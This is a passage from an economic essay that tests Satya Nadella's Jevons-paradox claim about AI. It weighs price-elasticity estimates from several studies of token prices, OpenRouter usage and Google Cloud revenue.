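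The rest of Google's traffic is also unlikely to grow the way a chat app's does. The number of search summaries can rise because Google shows them on more pages. Coding agents, including those used by Google's own programmers, can use far more tokens without gaining users. Separating the three factors would require Google to publish the number of requests and tokens for each product, with cached input counted separately.

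## Whether falling prices drove the growth

### Nadella and the Jevons paradox

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that it said was as good as OpenAI's o1. The company had reportedly built an earlier model, V3, for $5.6 million. Investors began to doubt that AI would need as many expensive chips as they had assumed. On 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 13 percent before the market opened and Microsoft's fell 3.8 percent (Rogelberg, *Satya Nadella believes Chinese AI startup DeepSeek could be a win*, 2025). Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, responded that day by posting "Jevons paradox strikes again!" and predicting that the use of AI would "skyrocket" as it became more efficient and accessible (Fortune, 2025).

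*Microsoft's AI grew 157% year over year* (Bakst, 2025) transcribes Microsoft's earnings call two days later. On the call, Nadella said that each new generation of models typically brought a more than tenfold gain in price performance through better software, and that greater efficiency would lead to "exponentially more demand". When an analyst asked about DeepSeek, he said that if token prices fall, "people can consume more, and there will be more apps written." He compared this to the arrival of cloud computing, after which customers bought more servers than before, though under another name. He also said that a leading model that costs too much to run won't generate any demand.

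The paradox is named after the English economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed in *The Coal Question* (1865) that Britain burned more coal after James Watt's steam engine made coal a more efficient source of power. He rejected the common assumption that using fuel economically would reduce consumption, writing that "the very contrary is the truth". The Kent Clark Center's *Coal, AI & Jevons* (2025) explains that efficient engines made coal attractive for more purposes, and that the paradox holds only if demand responds strongly to price. Jevons meant it as a warning that Britain might exhaust its mines, whereas Nadella presented it as good news for a company that sells computing.

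### What the paradox requires

Cheaper goods usually sell in larger quantities, so a rise in token use after a price cut is not yet a paradox. Jevons's claim was about total consumption of the resource, which for AI is computing. Investors also care about spending. The two can move differently:

spending = price per token × tokens

computing = computing per token × tokens

Spending rises after a price cut only if the price elasticity of demand (the percentage rise in quantity for each one percent fall in price) is above 1. If the price falls tenfold and token use rises 20-fold, spending doubles and the apparent elasticity is log 20 / log 10, or about 1.3. The calculation uses logarithms because percentages work poorly for changes this large.

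Total computing rises only if the number of tokens grows by a larger factor than computing per token falls. If prices fall by the same factor as computing per token, this again requires an elasticity above 1. But prices also fall when chips get cheaper or when companies accept smaller profits. Suppose the price falls tenfold, computing per token falls fourfold and token use rises sixfold. Total computing then rises by 50 percent, consistent with Jevons's paradox, while revenue from selling tokens falls by 40 percent.

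The figure of 1.3 in the first example includes growth that the price cut did not cause, because better models, new products and longer answers raise token use at any price. If these other causes alone would have raised it fivefold, the price cut accounts for only the remaining fourfold rise. The elasticity is then 0.6, and the price cut by itself would have reduced spending. The elasticity in this example falls below 1 if other causes more than double token use, which is a modest assumption for AI in 2024 and 2025.

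Shortages also make it harder to tell whether falling prices drove the growth. On the January 2025 call, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said that demand for its AI services exceeded its capacity, and Google was still short of capacity in mid-2026. A company that can't serve everyone at its current price can process more tokens as soon as its software improves, without cutting the price. Use then rises because of greater efficiency, not because customers are responding to a lower price.

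### Which price fell

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the price of reaching a fixed level of performance was falling between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. The steepest declines were the most recent, so Epoch AI was unsure whether they would last.

Later estimates are lower. In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues multiplied the tokens each model used on a benchmark by its price per token, so their measure accounts for the longer answers of reasoning models. Using price data from April 2024 onwards, they found that the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Part of that drop came from cheaper hardware and competition. After adjusting for both, they estimated the gain from better algorithms at about threefold a year.

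In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, published by Epoch AI in September 2026, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks fell 13-fold each year. For example, the cost of scoring 75 percent on a science exam fell from 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents in under 18 months. Prices fall fastest just after a level of performance is first reached, at 75-fold a year, and the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new capability before competitors catch up.

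List prices changed little from January 2025 to July 2026. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), which matches about 21,000 list prices with a measure of model capability based on benchmark scores, finds that individual models' prices fell by only about 7 percent a year, while the average price of the models on sale rose by about 7 percent a year. New models were better than the ones they replaced but cost about the same per token. Zhu estimates that the price of a given level of capability fell by about 40 percent a year, with a range of 10 to 59 percent.

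Zhu's 40 percent is far from Roodman and Bye's 13-fold fall, largely because the two studies measure different things. Roodman and Bye track the cheapest model that reaches a given score, which reflects what a buyer would pay by always switching to that model. Zhu's index covers the whole range of models on sale, including expensive ones. It also uses list prices, so it misses discounts and the savings from caching, which matter a great deal for agents.

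Some new models cost more per token than the ones before them. Google charged three times as much per token for Gemini 3.5 Flash as for Gemini 3 Flash. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) documents a roughly 600-fold fall in token prices between 2020 and 2026, but finds that the prices of flagship models did not follow this trend because developers charge a premium for reasoning.

The cost of a finished task is harder to establish. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running a benchmark on the latest models at the time stayed flat or rose, because newer models were larger and reasoned for longer. Zhu found no clear fall in the quality-adjusted price per task, but had to use token counts from mid-2026 for all earlier months, so the data can't rule out a fall.

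The apparent elasticity depends on which price is used. OpenRouter's token total has grown at least tenfold a year, and the table shows the elasticity that a tenfold rise would imply for each price.

| Price | Source | Change per year | Apparent elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest way to reach a fixed score | Roodman and Bye | 13-fold fall | 0.9 |
| Fixed score, 2024–2025 | Gundlach and colleagues | 5- to 10-fold fall | 1.0 to 1.4 |
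| Fixed capability, all models on sale | Zhu | 40 percent fall | 4.5 |
| Each model's own list price | Zhu | 7 percent fall | over 30 |
| Average model on sale | Zhu | 7 percent rise | negative |

An elasticity over 30 is implausibly high, and a negative one would mean that people buy more tokens because they cost more. Something other than the list price must have driven most of the growth.

### What OpenRouter's users paid

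Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, studied prices and use on OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure. They found that the price of matching the best performance available in 2023 had fallen about 1,000-fold, while the average price users paid per token stayed roughly constant. Users spent the savings on better models. A later version of the study, which asator quotes in *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, reports that the token-weighted median capability score of the models in use rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025.

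If the average price per token stayed constant, spending grew about as fast as token use, and people were buying more of a better product, not simply responding to cheaper tokens. Nadella's argument can still hold if it is about the price of capability, because a coding agent that was unaffordable in 2023 became affordable without any change in the average token price.

Aubakirova and colleagues compared price and use across the models on OpenRouter. Models priced 10 percent lower had only about 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use, an elasticity of 0.05 to 0.07. Taken literally, this elasticity implies that a tenfold price cut would raise use by less than a fifth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost about 13 times as much per token as Gemini 2.0 Flash ($1.96 against $0.15 per million tokens) but handled about one and a half times the volume. Some very cheap models had hardly any users.

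This comparison can't show what happens when all prices fall, for two reasons that work in opposite directions. Expensive models tend to be better, and their quality attracts users despite the price, which makes demand look less sensitive to price than it is. A model that is cheaper than its rivals can also take users from them without adding to the total, which makes total demand look more sensitive than it is. If every model became cheaper at once, users would have less reason to switch, and any growth would have to come from new uses.

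Aubakirova and colleagues see "some evidence" of the Jevons paradox in cheap, capable models such as Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3. They write that as these models got cheaper, developers built them into more products and total use rose sharply. They do not claim to test cause and effect, and their comparison does not separate the effect of the models' low prices from that of their quality and easy availability.

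Demirer and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of price. Several companies often host the same model on OpenRouter, and their prices change from day to day. Comparing these hosts holds the model constant, so differences in quality matter much less. The elasticity was just above 1 for each combination of model and host. Some of the customers a host gains after a price cut presumably come from other hosts of the same model, so the elasticity for the market as a whole is probably lower. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the Jevons paradox is unlikely to operate across the market in the short run.

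The mechanism Nadella described takes longer than a few days. Developers need months to write new applications, and companies need time to reorganize work around them. The long-run elasticity could therefore be well above 1, but estimating it would require a price change over months or years that was unrelated to better models. There has so far been no obvious example in the AI market.

### Tokens and money

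Revenue is another check on the token figures, since customers' spending is harder to inflate with repeated text. In October 2026, Google's customers were using its API about four and a half times as much as a year earlier. Google Cloud's revenue rose 103 percent in the third quarter. If API revenue had grown as fast as the rest of Google Cloud, revenue per token would have fallen by 55 percent.

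But Google Cloud also sells storage, databases and office software, and Google doesn't publish revenue for the API alone. Suppose the API brought in 20 percent of Google Cloud's revenue in 2025 and everything else grew by 50 percent. To produce the reported total, API revenue would have had to rise a little over fourfold, nearly as much as tokens did. If the API's share had been only 10 percent, its revenue would have had to rise almost sevenfold, and revenue per token would have gone up by half. The published figures fit all three cases.

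In 2026, Pichai and Altman both reported signs that customers were reaching the limits of their AI budgets. This suggests that their total bills had risen even though the price of a given level of capability had fallen, and that price now matters more to them than it did when AI was a minor expense.

A customer who spends a fixed budget in full has an elasticity of 1. If the price halves, the customer buys twice as many tokens. Price cuts would then keep token totals growing even if revenue from such customers stopped growing, so a forecaster who watched only tokens would not see that revenue had stalled.

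### How far Nadella was right

Nadella correctly predicted that use would soar, and the total amount of computing has risen too. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, while the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold. Each unit of computing could therefore support almost 1.8 times as much agent work, but companies still installed far more of it, the same pattern Jevons saw in coal. These figures measure capacity rather than use, but suppliers were short of chips, so little capacity probably stood idle.

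The case that falling prices drove the growth is strongest for agents. OpenRouter's users paid about $34 per million tokens for GPT-4, one of the older models still on the service. At that price, the ten-call, 100,000-token agent task described earlier would cost $3.40. At late-2026 prices for GPT-6.1 Sol, it costs between 9 and 24 cents. Few developers would let an agent run all day at the older price. But GPT-4 couldn't complete most of the tasks people now give agents, so a low price alone would not have created this demand. Agents needed both cheap tokens and capable models, so there is no unique way to divide the growth between the two.

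The Kent Clark Center doubted from the start that demand would rise enough to protect the technology companies' revenues, calling the idea "at best, questionable". It pointed out that DeepSeek also threatened their profits by making the market more competitive. More tokens, or even more spending, need not mean more profit for any particular company. Nadella also had an interest in the argument, since Microsoft was spending heavily on data centres and its shareholders were worried.

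The economic historian Albert Schram, whom Rogelberg cites, raised an environmental objection in 2023, arguing that more efficient AI could increase the use of data storage and natural resources. An elasticity below 1 would not remove this concern. Suppose computing per token and price both fall tenfold and the elasticity is 0.6. Token use then rises fourfold, and total computing falls to 40 percent of its earlier level, rather than the 10 percent it would reach if token use stayed the same. Economists call this partial loss of savings a rebound effect. In the extreme case, the Jevons paradox, the rebound is larger than the saving and total use rises.

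Users pay nothing for many of the tokens in Google's total, such as those used for the AI summaries above search results. Cheaper computing can still increase this use, because it lets Google show summaries on more pages or run a better model for the same money. The relevant elasticity is how much Google increases this use when its own costs fall. Google does not publish its cost per token or the number of summaries it shows.
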